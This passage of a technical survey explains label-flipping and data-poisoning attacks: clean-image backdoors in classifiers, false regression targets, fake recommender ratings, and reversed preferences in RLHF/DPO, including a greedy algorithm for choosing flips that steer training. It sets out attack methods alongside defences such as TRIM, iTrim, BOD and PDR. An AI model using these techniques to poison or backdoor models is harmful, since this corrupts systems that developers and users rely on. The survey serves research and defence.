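That average hides most of the damage, which falls on the attacked class. When Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, average precision on that class was around 20 points lower. Many ordinary photographs contain both people and cars, so they set off the backdoor too. The attacker also cannot add this trigger to an arbitrary image, and has to find or stage a suitable scene.

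*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (Rong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a trigger for single-label classifiers that the attacker can add at will. The attacker computes a random weighted sum of the pixels in a 3×3 corner square of each training image, then relabels the 5% of images with the highest sums as the target class. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker slightly changes a new image's corner pixels to raise its sum. On CIFAR-10, this worked for 48.2% of the altered images. Images whose sums were already high were classified as the target class 89.9% of the time. If 5% of test images have such sums, the backdoor causes errors on about 4% of the test set even when no attacker alters the images.

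A rarer trigger reduces this side effect, but gives the model fewer examples to learn it from. Xu and colleagues therefore search for a feature that is especially easy to learn. They train a generator that redraws an image in one of two styles, together with two other networks. One checks that the results look like real images of the right class, and the other tells the two styles apart. The attacker uses this last network to find the real images that best fit one style, then relabels them. Later, the attacker can set off the backdoor by redrawing any image in that style.

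On CIFAR-10, the attacker relabelled 225 images, or 0.5% of those outside the target class. The attack succeeded 97.9% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. In these experiments, the attacker also gave the generator the true class of each image to be redrawn, which is easy for someone who can see the image.

In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) find the trigger by looking for a pattern that many images nearly share. They represent each image by either a 4×4 corner patch or its low-frequency components, which capture broad variations in brightness and colour. They then find the image with the most close neighbours in this representation, relabel those neighbours, and copy the image's patch or components into new images to activate the backdoor.

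On ImageNet, relabelling 1% of the images gave the low-frequency version a 99.68% success rate, with clean accuracy unchanged at 69.8%. The patch version reached 70.2% with 1% of labels flipped and 99.2% with 3%. These flips would be easy to notice. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so relabelling 1% puts about 12,800 false examples into a class that normally has about 1,300. Lee and colleagues assume that the attacker also trains the model, so nobody else has to see the labels. A dishonest annotator would have to hand the labels to someone else, who could notice the flips.

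### What each attacker has to know

| Attack | Who or what determines the trigger | Training data needed | Knowledge of the victim's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | The attacker, in advance | Most of the images and labels | A similar architecture usually helps |
| Object combination | Which objects often appear together | The labels, to find the combination | None |
| Corner-pixel sum | Random weights | Images and labels | None |
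| Generated style | A trained generator | 10% of the data was enough on CIFAR-10 | None |
| Shared patch or low-frequency pattern | A search for common patterns | A sample of 10,000 images in the search | None to choose the flips |

FLIP's success depends most on how much of the training data the attacker can see. With 1,500 flipped labels, Jha and colleagues measured a success rate of 98.5% when the attacker had access to 80% of the data, 74.1% with 40%, and 21.8% with 20%. A labelling company might see enough of a dataset for the attack to work, but a single crowd worker probably would not. When Xu and colleagues gave FLIP and their own attack access to 10% of CIFAR-10, FLIP's success rate was 20.4% and theirs was 90.3%. Computing power is less of an obstacle, since training one expert and generating one set of labels take under an hour on a single graphics processor.

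The two papers disagree about how much the attacker must know about the victim's architecture. Jha and colleagues call FLIP robust to a mismatch, while Xu and colleagues call it highly sensitive. The original results support either description, depending on the networks. Labels designed on ResNet-32 succeeded 98.0% of the time against ResNet-18, better than labels designed on ResNet-18 itself. They succeeded 63.0% of the time against VGG-19 and 40.2% against a large pretrained vision transformer. The transformer is a different kind of network, and the victim retrained only its last layer.

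Xu and colleagues also made FLIP's task harder by applying the trigger to images of every class except the target. When Jha and colleagues made the same change, the success rate with 500 flips fell from 87.2% to 58.1%, but it was still 95.6% with 1,500 flips.

### When another model supplies the labels

Developers often train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. The teacher's outputs serve as soft labels, so anyone who controls the teacher also controls the labels. An ordinary backdoor rarely passes from teacher to student. If the student's training images do not contain the trigger, nothing activates the teacher's hidden behaviour. Jha and colleagues distilled a teacher whose backdoor worked 99.9% of the time, and in the student it worked 0.2% of the time.

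Label-only methods can get past this protection. If the attacker skips FLIP's rounding step and supplies the optimised soft labels directly, the student learns the backdoor, with a success rate of 98.7% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Lee and colleagues' backdoors survive ordinary distillation because some clean images already contain something close to the trigger, and the teacher gives those images the wrong label. In their ImageNet test with a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, both versions kept success rates above 96%, while four ordinary backdoors fell below 1%. The backdoor disappeared when the student trained on a 50-class subset of ImageNet that left out the target class.

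## False target values in regression and how trimming removes them

In regression, a label is a number, often called the target value, such as a house price or a dose of medicine. An attacker can choose how far to move the target value, whereas in classification they can only pick another class. Under the usual training method, the harm grows with the distance.

### Why one false value is enough

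Regression usually uses least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Suppose the training data are five points on the line y = x, for x = 1 to 5. Least squares gives a slope of +1. An attacker then reports the last value as −5 instead of 5. The fitted line becomes y = 4 − x, with a slope of −1 instead of +1.

For these five inputs, the slope is a weighted sum of the target values:

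slope = −0.2y₁ − 0.1y₂ + 0.1y₄ + 0.2y₅.

Each unit the attacker subtracts from the last value lowers the slope by 0.2, no matter how far it has already moved. Reporting that value as −5,000 would make the slope −1,000. The weights also determine which values are worth attacking. Changing a value at either end tilts the line most, while changing the middle one only shifts it up or down.

The breakdown point of a method is the smallest share of the data an attacker must corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far. For least squares, one example is enough, so the breakdown point approaches zero as the dataset grows. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) notes that a small fraction of outliers in the labels or inputs can bias least squares arbitrarily. The median of a list of numbers has a breakdown point of about one half. No regression method can exceed one half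 against an attacker who sees the data, because the attacker can put half of the values exactly on a different line.

The breakdown point assumes that the attacker can report any number. A developer would probably notice a house price of −5,000, so realistic attackers keep to plausible values. This limits the damage, but it can still be large.

### Dropping the worst-fitting points

An obvious defence is to trim the data: fit a line, drop the point with the largest error, refit, and repeat, considering all the points again each time. In the five-point example, the errors around y = 4 − x are −2, 0, 2, 4 and −4, so the true point at x = 4 and the false one at x = 5 have equally large errors. Dropping the false point recovers y = x, but dropping the true one gives a line with a slope of about −1.57. The true point then has by far the largest error, so the procedure drops it again every time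 and never removes the false one.

Moving the false point further would not break the tie. At that point, the fitted line shifts by 60% of the distance the attacker moved the point, which leaves an error of 40% of that distance. The true point at x = 4 always has an error of the same size.

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, developed trimming into a defence called TRIM. The defender has N training examples and has to specify how many of them, p, are false:

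1. Pick N − p examples at random and train the model on them.
2. Compute the model's error on all N examples.
3. Keep the N − p examples with the smallest errors and retrain on those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss on the kept examples stops changing.

The procedure can be used with any model that has a loss for each example, including one trained on preference pairs. It always stops, because no round can raise the loss on the kept examples and there are finitely many sets of examples it could keep. In the tests, it took a few dozen rounds at most.

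But TRIM can stop at a wrong answer. In the five-point example, there are five ways to choose the first four points:

| Point left out at the start | Result |
|---|---|
| x = 1 | Stuck at a slope of −2 |
| x = 2 | The tie between x = 4 and x = 5 again |
| x = 3 | Stuck at a slope of about −1.57 |
| x = 4 | Stuck at a slope of about −1.57 |
| x = 5 | Recovers y = x |

A defender could run TRIM from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest loss, which here would be y = x. This probably helps less on large datasets, where almost every random subset contains about the same share of false values.

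Jagielski and colleagues also proved a bound on the error, but it applies to the best possible choice of examples to keep, which TRIM may not find. Suppose there are n genuine examples and p false ones, and let α = p/n. With the best choice, the model's average squared error on at least (1 − α)n of the genuine examples is at most 1/(1 − α) times the loss of a model trained on the genuine examples alone. With one false example for every five genuine ones, that factor is 1.25.

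The proof starts with the n genuine examples, which are one possible choice, so the best choice has a loss no higher than theirs. At most p of the examples in the best choice are false, so at least n − p are genuine, and the total squared error of the genuine ones can't exceed the total for the whole set.

In the five-point example, the guarantee is a perfect fit to at least three of the four true points. The line with slope −1.57 fits none of them, which shows that the guarantee can fail when trimming does not find the best choice. The guarantee also does not cover the remaining genuine examples. If those were all of one kind, such as the most expensive houses, the model could be badly wrong about that kind.

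### Hard thresholding

*Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015) had already analysed a very similar procedure, TORRENT. The paper traces the idea to Legendre, who in 1805 recommended rejecting observations whose errors looked too large. TORRENT starts with all the examples instead of a random subset. In each round it fits the model, drops the share β of examples with the largest errors, and refits on the rest. This all-or-nothing cut is called hard thresholding.

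Their attacker changes only target values, so this is label flipping in the strict sense. The attacker is also a strong one, who sees all the inputs, true values and random noise before choosing what to change. If the data contain no errors apart from the false values, TORRENT recovers the true parameters to any desired precision under two conditions. First, β must be at least the true share of false values. Second, after a suitable rescaling of the inputs,

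(1 + √2) Λ / λ < 1.

Λ is the largest eigenvalue that the sum of the matrices xxᵀ can have over a group containing a share β of the inputs, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue it can have over a group containing a share 1 − β. The condition therefore rules out data in which a few inputs have too much influence on the fit in some direction. The five-point example fails this condition badly. With one point to drop, the left-hand side is at least 3.6 under any rescaling, because the point at x = 5 has so much influence on the slope.

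For inputs drawn from a normal distribution, the second condition holds with high probability if there are enough examples and β is below 1/65, or about 1.5%. The method can work far beyond that limit. On a problem with 50,000 input features and 40% of the target values corrupted, a faster variant had lower error than the best competing solvers and ran more than 20 times as fast. But other false values might do more harm than the ones tested, so the proved limit is safer to rely on against a capable attacker.

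Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression*, choose the cut-off adaptively and use randomness to escape bad stopping points. With enough data, their method finds the true parameters even when nearly all the target values are false. This is possible only because the attacker in their setting picks the false values without seeing the data, and so cannot make them fit a different line.

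### Tests with altered target values

Few experiments change only the target values of existing examples. Solla and Royset (2026) include one in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* to demonstrate a new optimisation method. The outer problem is to choose changes to the training target values that maximise the error on a validation set. The inner problem is to train an elastic net, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. The data are synthetic, with 50 input features and 100 training examples, and the results are averages over five datasets.

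The attack roughly doubled the validation error, from 8.48 to between 16.0 and 17.0 depending on the version of the method. Solla and Royset say the error more than doubled, but only 17.0 is more than twice 8.48. The most damaging of 2,000 random changes within the same budget raised the error to 11.3. The attacker knew the validation set, and the error on separate test data was lower, at 12.7 to 13.4.

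Solla and Royset give the size of the attack as 3% of the magnitude of the target values. The attacker could change all 100 values, and no single change was limited to 3%, but the squares of the changes could sum to at most 100. The 3% appears to compare that cap with the sum of the squared target values. If so, the changes amount to about 17% of the targets in unsquared terms.

The experiment includes no defence, but trimming would probably do little against this attack. Trimming relies on a majority of untouched examples, and this attack may change every example. Many of the changes would also be hard to tell from ordinary noise, because the cap limits the average squared change to 1 per example, while the clean model's average squared error on validation data is 8.48.

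*Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) studies models that predict quantities to be minimised, such as travel times, for software that then picks the option with the lowest total. The defence uses a small trusted sample, whose target values are known to be correct, to find training examples that lead to bad decisions and give them less weight. Unlike trimming, it does not require knowing how many values are false. In tests on randomly generated problems and on finding shortest paths, it reduced how much worse the chosen options were than the best ones. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the method gives a lower score, and so less weight, to an example whose target values have been shifted to favour a different decision.

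### Tests with injected points

Most of the evidence on TRIM comes from attackers who add whole examples and so choose the inputs as well as the target values. Jagielski and colleagues scaled all the data to between 0 and 1 and tested two attacks:

- OptP copies random training examples and changes their target values. It then adjusts the inputs, and usually the target values too, step by step in the direction that raises the model's error.
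- StatP draws new points with the same mean and covariance as the training data, pushes every input to 0 or 1, and gives each point whichever extreme target value does more harm. It is much faster and only needs to query the model.

How far the attacker moves the target values greatly affects the model's error. In one test on house prices, OptP started either by mirroring each value, so that 0.8 became 0.2, or by moving it to the opposite end of the range. With 20% of the training set poisoned, the second choice led to about three times the error of the first.

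The tests used 1,400 records from each of three datasets: doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. The poisoned share ranged from 4% to 20%. In the worst case, the OptP attack raised the mean squared error to 155.7 times its original value. Poisoning at 20% changed one model's predicted warfarin dose by at least 139% for half of the patients. With the TRIM defence, the error was never more than 1% above that of a model trained on clean data.

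Older methods did much worse. Huber regression penalises large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square, which limits the influence of any one false value. In one case, the error was still 3.28 times as high as with no defence. Jagielski and colleagues explain that such methods look for outliers, while the attacks they designed produce points that resemble the genuine data.

Huber regression did far better in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020). The paper's attack, Flip, is closer to a label flip. It takes real inputs whose target values are near one end of the plausible range, moves those values to the other end, and adds the results to the training set. The attacker needs only a similar dataset, not any knowledge of the model.

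They added 2% of such points to the warfarin data, about the share that each of its 59 contributors had supplied on average. Across seven types of model, the median error rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose fell by 21%. Huber regression's error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46, probably because Huber regression limits the effect of extreme target values but not of extreme inputs, and Flip uses ordinary inputs. If so, false target values alone are easier to resist than fully invented examples, at least for linear models.

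The opposite may hold for flexible models. When Müller and colleagues used StatP against a neural network, 10% poisoning raised the error only from 0.051 to 0.055. Genuine data rarely have inputs at the extremes, so the network could fit the false points there without changing its predictions elsewhere. Flip's false values contradict genuine examples with similar inputs, so a model cannot fit both well. At 4% poisoning, Flip doubled most models' average error across 26 datasets.

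### Guessing how many values are false

Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of false points, which a real defender would not know. Müller and colleagues poisoned three datasets at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with guesses of that rate from 0% to 10%. Test error was lowest when the guess was right. Guessing too low left false points in the data, and guessing too high removed genuine examples that the model needed.

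The iTrim defence estimates the poisoning rate by running TRIM with increasing guesses and recording the training loss each time. The loss falls steeply while false points remain and then levels off. iTrim picks the first guess at which the loss drops by less than a threshold, 0.001 in the experiments. On the warfarin data with 2% poisoning, iTrim brought the median error back to 8.51, almost the same as with clean data.

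iTrim also beat TRIM across the 26 datasets. In that comparison, however, TRIM assumed 14% poisoning while the true rate was never above 10%, so part of the advantage comes from giving TRIM a bad guess. Müller and colleagues chose the threshold using the same datasets, although they report that values from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well. A more serious limitation is that the loss levels off so clearly only because Flip's values are extreme. If the false values were close to the true ones, there might be no visible bend to find.

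Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested attacks of that kind. Their attacker adds points that balance raising the model's error against staying close to a clean model's predictions. Each point does less harm, so the attacker adds more of them. In a synthetic example, TRIM removed several genuine points and none of the false ones, and its line was further from the truth than the line fitted with no defence. On four real datasets, when the attacker put most weight on avoiding detection, most of the defences tested, including TRIM and Huber regression, also gave worse predictions than no defence.

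These attackers changed inputs as well as target values, so the results do not apply directly to label flips. However, they exploited the assumption that false examples have the largest errors, which an attacker who changes only target values can also exploit. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that fits a model which also estimates its own uncertainty, and rejects points according to where they fall within that uncertainty. It does not need an estimate of the number of false points, and it did better than the earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and there were many false points.

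## False ratings and clicks in recommender systems

A recommender system predicts which films, products or posts each person will like. It learns from a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Most cells are empty, and the system estimates their values from the cells people have filled.

With explicit feedback, a filled cell contains a rating, for example from one to five stars. The user and the item are the input and the rating is the label, so changing a five to a one is a label flip. Many platforms rely more on implicit feedback, such as clicks and purchases. With clicks, a cell is 1 if the user clicked on the item and 0 if not, and the recommender treats a 1 as approval. A 0 is ambiguous, since the user may never have seen the item. An attacker can flip a 0 to a 1 by adding a false click, or a 1 to a 0 by deleting a real click.

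The 1s are scarce, so each one matters. In Beauty, a public dataset used in *Efficient Bi-Level Optimization for Recommendation Denoising* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2022), the average user has interacted with about nine of 12,099 items. One false click would be about a tenth of the data the recommender has on such a user.

### Altered feedback and fake users

Nearly all published attacks add fake users instead of altering the feedback of real ones, because anyone can open an account but few people can edit someone else's history. *PORE* (2023), which presents a provably robust recommender, describes data poisoning as the creation of fake users with carefully chosen ratings. The survey *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) calls attacks on existing interactions relatively rare in practice.

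*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier attack on YouTube, Google and Amazon that used cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests the visitor never intended. The attack added false clicks to real people's histories, which is label flipping in the strict sense.

Changing a rating does more damage than adding one, because it also removes a true rating. Suppose a film has ten ratings that average 4.0. If an attacker changes two fives to ones, the average falls to 3.2. An attacker who could only add one-star ratings would need four of them to lower the average that far.

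An attacker who alters existing ratings is limited by how many the film has. If it has three, the attacker can flip only three, while fake users can add hundreds of new ratings. Click data has no such limit, because it records a 0 for every user who hasn't clicked on the film, and the attacker could flip any of those to a 1.

### How one change spreads

Matrix factorisation, a standard method, gives each user i a short list of numbers uᵢ and each item j a list vⱼ. The predicted rating is the product uᵢ·vⱼ. Training chooses the numbers to minimise

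Σ (rᵢⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ)² + λ(Σ‖uᵢ‖² + Σ‖vⱼ‖²),

where the first sum covers the known ratings rᵢⱼ and λ penalises large numbers. A common procedure holds the items fixed while it fits the users, then holds the users fixed while it fits the items, and repeats.

If an attacker changes one of user i's ratings by δ, the next fit moves that user's numbers by

δ (λI + Σⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ)⁻¹ vⱼ,

where the sum covers the items the user has rated. The sum grows with every rating, so the change is usually largest for people who have rated little. The same formula with the roles swapped gives the change in the item's numbers.

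In the film example, suppose each list contains a single number and λ is zero. If all ten raters have the number 1, the film's best-fitting number is its average rating, so the two flips lower it from 4.0 to 3.2. For someone with the number 1.2 who has never rated the film, the predicted rating drops from 4.8 to 3.84.

The attack also changes predicted ratings for other films. Suppose one of the two people whose fives became ones has rated only one other film, giving it a 3, and that film's number is also 4. Before the attack, this person's best number was (5×4 + 3×4)/(4² + 4²) = 1. It is now (1×3.2 + 3×4)/(3.2² + 4²) ≈ 0.58, so their predicted rating for any other film with the number 4 drops from 4.0 to 2.3. In the next round, the second film's number rises to fit this person's 3, which changes its predicted ratings for everyone else.

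Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, used such formulas to optimise the ratings of fake users. Their attacker repeatedly computes how each false rating affects the trained model and adjusts the rating to do more harm. The goal can be to make all predictions worse, to promote or bury chosen items, or to promote an item while disturbing the rest as little as possible. A fake user's ratings affect real users only through the items. The same calculation would work for altered ratings if it also included each rating's direct effect on the numbers the model learns for the user who gave it.

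### MetaC, an optimised attack

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, designed an attack called MetaC to promote chosen items. It measures success by the hit ratio, HR@k, which is the share of users whose top k recommendations include the item. The attack is a bilevel problem:

- Outer: choose the fake users' ratings to maximise the average HR@k of the target items.
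- Inner: train the recommender on the real and fake ratings together.

The budget caps the number of fake users and allows each one 15 ratings. The attacker knows all the data and the algorithm. MetaC has to choose both which items to rate and what rating to give, so it works with probabilities first:

1. Connect every fake user to every candidate item, and give each connection five probabilities, one per star rating.
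2. Train the recommender for 100 steps on the real and fake ratings.
3. Calculate how each probability affects the target items' predicted ratings relative to those of all items. This replaces the hit ratio, which changes in jumps and so gives the attacker no gradient to follow.
4. Adjust the probabilities to favour the targets, rescale them to add up to 1, and return to step 2.
5. At the end, keep the 15 connections per fake user with the highest single probability, and use the star rating that has it.

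Lai and colleagues promoted five randomly chosen items in each of two datasets, one of Yelp reviews and one of Amazon film and television reviews. The table shows HR@50 for matrix factorisation. In the random attack, fake users give the target items the highest rating and rate other items at random.

| Fake users, as a share of real ones | Yelp, random | Yelp, MetaC | Amazon, random | Amazon, MetaC |
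|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 38.9% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.3% | 44.6% | 61.4% | 37.6% | 40.9% |
| 1% | 68.2% | 92.9% | 41.8% | 95.7% |
| 2% | 90.9% | 97.2% | 78.7% | 98.6% |

These budgets are large relative to the number of ratings per item. The Amazon dataset has 39,578 users and an average of about three ratings per item (before Lai and colleagues removed the rarest users and items). With 1% fake users, a target could gain nearly 400 top ratings, over a hundred times the average. No attacker could do that by altering existing ratings, so these success rates do not apply to flipping attacks. The random attack gave the targets just as many top ratings but reached only 41.8%, so MetaC's choice of the fake users' other ratings clearly matters.

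The Yelp dataset has only 201 businesses, so a list of 50 covers about a quarter of them. Adding 1% fake users raised HR@10, a harder test, from 21.4% to 70.1%.

### Attacks with fewer accounts

On a platform with a million users, 1% is 10,000 fake accounts. Mao and colleagues designed IndirectAD to need far fewer. Besides the target item, the attacker picks a trigger item that is easy to promote to the intended audience. The fake users interact with both items, so the recommender learns to associate them and the target benefits from the trigger item's appeal.

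On Amazon book data, ten fake accounts, or 0.1% of users, raised the target's HR@20 from zero to 1.14%, while an earlier attack had no effect. Five accounts raised it to 0.38%. These percentages correspond to only 12 and 4 people in a test group of about 1,050. On MovieLens, a film-rating dataset, a single fake account raised HR@20 from 5.82% to 6.20%, but that increase is smaller than the difference between two results for the same recommender without any attack (5.36% and 5.82%).

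Attacks are less effective when the attacker does not know the victim's model. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, show that an existing attack raised its targets' hit ratio by 32% on the model it was designed for but by only 16% to 22% on three others. Their method shifts the substitute model's parameters in the direction that most weakens the attack, then optimises the fake users against the shifted model. They report that the resulting attacks transfer significantly better. *AlignPoison* (2026) uses fake histories to attack generative recommenders, which produce recommendations much as a language model produces text. All three of these recent attacks inject users, so their results do not directly measure the effect of altered feedback.

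### Why unusual taste looks like fraud

The most common defence against fake users looks for suspicious profiles before training. Zhang and colleagues list the usual warning signs. One of them is rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA), which for a user who has rated n items is

(1/n) Σ |user's rating − item's average| / (number of ratings the item has).

Another is the user's average correlation with their most similar neighbours. Attackers tend to have a high RDMA and a low correlation.

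Genuine users with unusual taste can look like attackers to a detector that divides each rating's distance from the item's average by the item's number of ratings, then sums the results for each user. A one-star rating adds 3/10 = 0.3 to the sum if the film averages 4.0 over ten ratings, but only 0.003 if it has the same average over 1,000. Someone who dislikes obscure films that their few other viewers love therefore looks far more suspicious than someone who dislikes famous ones. Gifts and accidental clicks also make honest histories look odd. A stricter threshold catches more fraud but penalises more of these honest users, whose recommendations then get worse.

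Even the data for testing fraud detectors can mislabel honest users as fake. In their Amazon dataset, Lai and colleagues counted a review as fake unless more than 70% of voters had found it helpful, and counted anyone with a fake review as a fake user. Half of the users count as fake under that rule, but many of them may simply have written reviews that other people disliked.

A capable attacker can also make fake users look ordinary. One version of Li and colleagues' attack keeps false ratings close to each item's average, which makes the attack only slightly weaker. The one statistical test they used could not distinguish the items rated by fake users from those rated by real users, though other tests might have found a difference.

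A defender who knew to reverse a published detector's scores could use it against IndirectAD. The detector's AUROC was at most 0.22, which Mao and colleagues call extremely low. Random guessing gives 0.5, so the detector usually rated fake users as less suspicious than real ones. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of at least 0.78.

Profile checks are a poor defence against altered feedback. If an attacker flips one of a genuine user's 50 ratings, the other 49 still look normal, and averages like RDMA dilute the change. Deleting the user to remove the false rating would also discard the 49 true ones.

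### When the fraud labels are wrong

GraphRfi, a recommender from 2020, detects fraud during training. A classifier that learns from users already labelled "fake" or "normal" uses each user's behaviour to estimate the probability that the user is genuine. GraphRfi multiplies the user's squared rating errors by this probability, so suspected fakes have less influence.

Lai and colleagues found that GraphRfi fails under MetaC because of mistakes in the defender's labels. In their main tests, the defender correctly labelled 30% of the injected users as fake and wrongly labelled the rest as normal. At first, the classifier gave the missed fakes high suspicion scores. As training went on, it learned to reproduce their false labels, and their scores fell almost to those of genuine users. GraphRfi then gave their ratings nearly full weight. Deleting the correctly labelled fakes did not reliably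 help, because it also removed the examples from which the classifier learned to recognise fakes.

Their alternative, PDR (Posterior-Detection Recommender), treats the fraud labels as uncertain. It first gives users labelled "fake" a 99% probability of being fake and users labelled "normal" a 20% probability. A neural network then estimates the same probability from each user's behaviour. When that estimate is confidently high, PDR moves the starting probability 5% of the way towards it. For example, a starting value of 20% and an estimate of 90% give 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 90% = 23.5%. When the estimate is confidently low, PDR cuts the starting probability by 5% of its value, then subtracts 5% of the network's estimated probability that the user is genuine, stopping at zero. If the estimate were 10%, the probability of being genuine would be 90%, and the same user would drop to 0.95 × 20% −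 0.05 × 90% = 14.5%. These adjustments begin once the network classifies users reasonably well but before it memorises the wrong labels.

The next table gives the target items' HR@10 for matrix factorisation with 2% fake users. A good defence keeps HR@10 close to its value without an attack. PoisonT is an earlier attack, and "fixed labels" means the same detector with no allowance for wrong labels.

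| Dataset and attack | No attack | No defence | Fixed labels | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, PoisonT | 21.4% | 46.7% | 30.4% | 26.7% |
| Yelp, MetaC | 21.4% | 88.0% | 40.1% | 36.4% |
| Amazon, PoisonT | 18.3% | 40.7% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Amazon, MetaC | 18.3% | 92.3% | 62.4% | 55.7% |

PDR came closest to the original value every time, but in three of the four rows most of the improvement came from having a detector at all. Against MetaC on the Amazon data, the targets still appeared three times as often as they should have. An adaptive attacker might do better, because MetaC simulates a training loss that leaves out the fraud detector.

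### Weighting each interaction

A defence against flips has to judge individual ratings or clicks. One method, T-CE, gives less weight to clicks with a high loss, on the assumption that false clicks are hard for the recommender to fit. It has the same trouble with unusual taste, since a genuine click that is out of character for the user also has a high loss. It can also miss coordinated false clicks, which can have a low loss because the recommender learns the pattern they share.

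Wang and colleagues' method, BOD, instead learns the weights during training. Storing a weight for every user-item pair would take too much memory (24 billion weights for their largest dataset), so a small network computes each weight from the numbers that represent the user and the item. BOD treats the choice of weights as a bilevel problem but needs no trusted sample. It trains the recommender with two different loss functions and adjusts the weights until both push the model in similar directions. The reasoning is that the two losses mostly agree on genuine clicks and disagree on false ones.

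On the Beauty dataset, a neural recommender called NCF had a recall@20 (the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top 20) of 10.8% with ordinary training, 11.2% with T-CE and 13.5% with BOD. Some of BOD's gain may come from using two losses rather than from the weights, because recall fell to 12.1% or 12.9% when the recommender was trained with only one of the losses. On the largest dataset, with a different recommender, one pass through the data took 97 seconds with BOD, 89 with ordinary training and more than 550 with the other denoising methods.

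Wang and colleagues also added false interactions equal to 5% to 20% of the Beauty data. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to label flipping, because it turns 0s into 1s. Recommendations got worse with every method, but BOD remained the most accurate and its accuracy fell the least. However, the added interactions were not optimised to do harm. An attacker who knew about BOD could also look for false clicks on which the two losses agree.

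## Reversed preferences in language-model training

Language models also learn from people's choices between responses. A developer has a model write two responses to the same prompt and asks a labeller which is better. That choice is the label, so flipping it records the rejected response as the preferred one.

Developers use these pairs in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model that scores responses. It models the probability that a labeller prefers response a to response b as σ(score of a − score of b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly, while keeping it close to its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

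### What a flip does to the DPO loss

For a prompt x with winner a and loser b, the DPO loss is −log σ(z), where

z = β [ log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)) ].

- π(a|x) is the probability that the model being trained writes response a to prompt x.
- π₀(a|x) is the same probability for the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before preference training.
- β is a positive constant. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.
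- z is the margin. It is positive if training has raised the winner's probability by a larger factor than the loser's.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the winner 20 times as likely and the loser half as likely. Then z = 0.1 × log 40 ≈ 0.369, and the loss is 0.526. If an attacker swaps the two responses, z becomes −0.369 and the loss rises to 0.895. The increase equals the original z, because log(1 + eᶻ) − log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) = z for every z.

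Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out what this means for a simple kind of model called a log-linear policy. A frozen encoder turns each prompt and response into a feature vector ψ(x, a) of length at most 1, and the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, a)). Training changes only the parameters θ. When the loss compares two responses to the same prompt, the normalising factor cancels, which leaves

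z = β (θ − θ₀)·v, with v = ψ(x, a) − ψ(x, b),

where θ₀ contains the reference model's parameters. A flip adds z to the loss, and the gradient of z is βv. So the flip shifts the gradient by the fixed vector βv, whatever the current parameters are.

Log-linear DPO is in effect logistic regression on feature differences, so flipping a preference shifts the gradient by an amount that stays the same throughout training. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attack used the same property to pick new flips in every round. An attacker can also use it to plan where training will end.

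### Steering training towards a target

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at parameters θ†. Yang and colleagues include a penalty on the distance from θ₀, which gives the loss a single minimum, where the gradient is zero. Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at θ†, summed over all pairs. The attacker then needs a set of flips for which

g† + Σ βvᵢ = 0,

where the sum covers the flipped pairs. The bilevel problem has become a search for a few vectors, from a fixed list, that add up to −g†. The attacker can check a candidate set by addition, without training a model. Finding the smallest set is still computationally intractable in general, and there may be no exact solution. If the sum misses by a vector of length ε, training ends within ε/m of the target, where m is the minimum curvature of the loss.

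The attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips, because feature vectors have length at most 1, so v has length at most 2 and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. If ‖g†‖ is 40 and β is 0.1, the minimum is 200 flips. The attacker can reach this minimum only if all the vectors have full length and point the same way. A refined bound uses the largest cosine similarity between any two of the vectors. If that is 0.263, a value from one of the paper's tests, the minimum in this example rises to 389.

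Apart from the penalty, g† is itself a sum of terms proportional to β, so a small β may not protect the model, even though the formula seems to imply that it does. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found that a language model was easier to poison when β was lower.

Yang and colleagues propose two algorithms for choosing the flips. Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A) is greedy:

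1. Start with the remainder r = −g†.
2. Find the unflipped pair whose vector βvᵢ lines up best with r, regardless of length.
3. Flip it and subtract its vector from r.
4. Repeat until r is small enough or the flip budget runs out.

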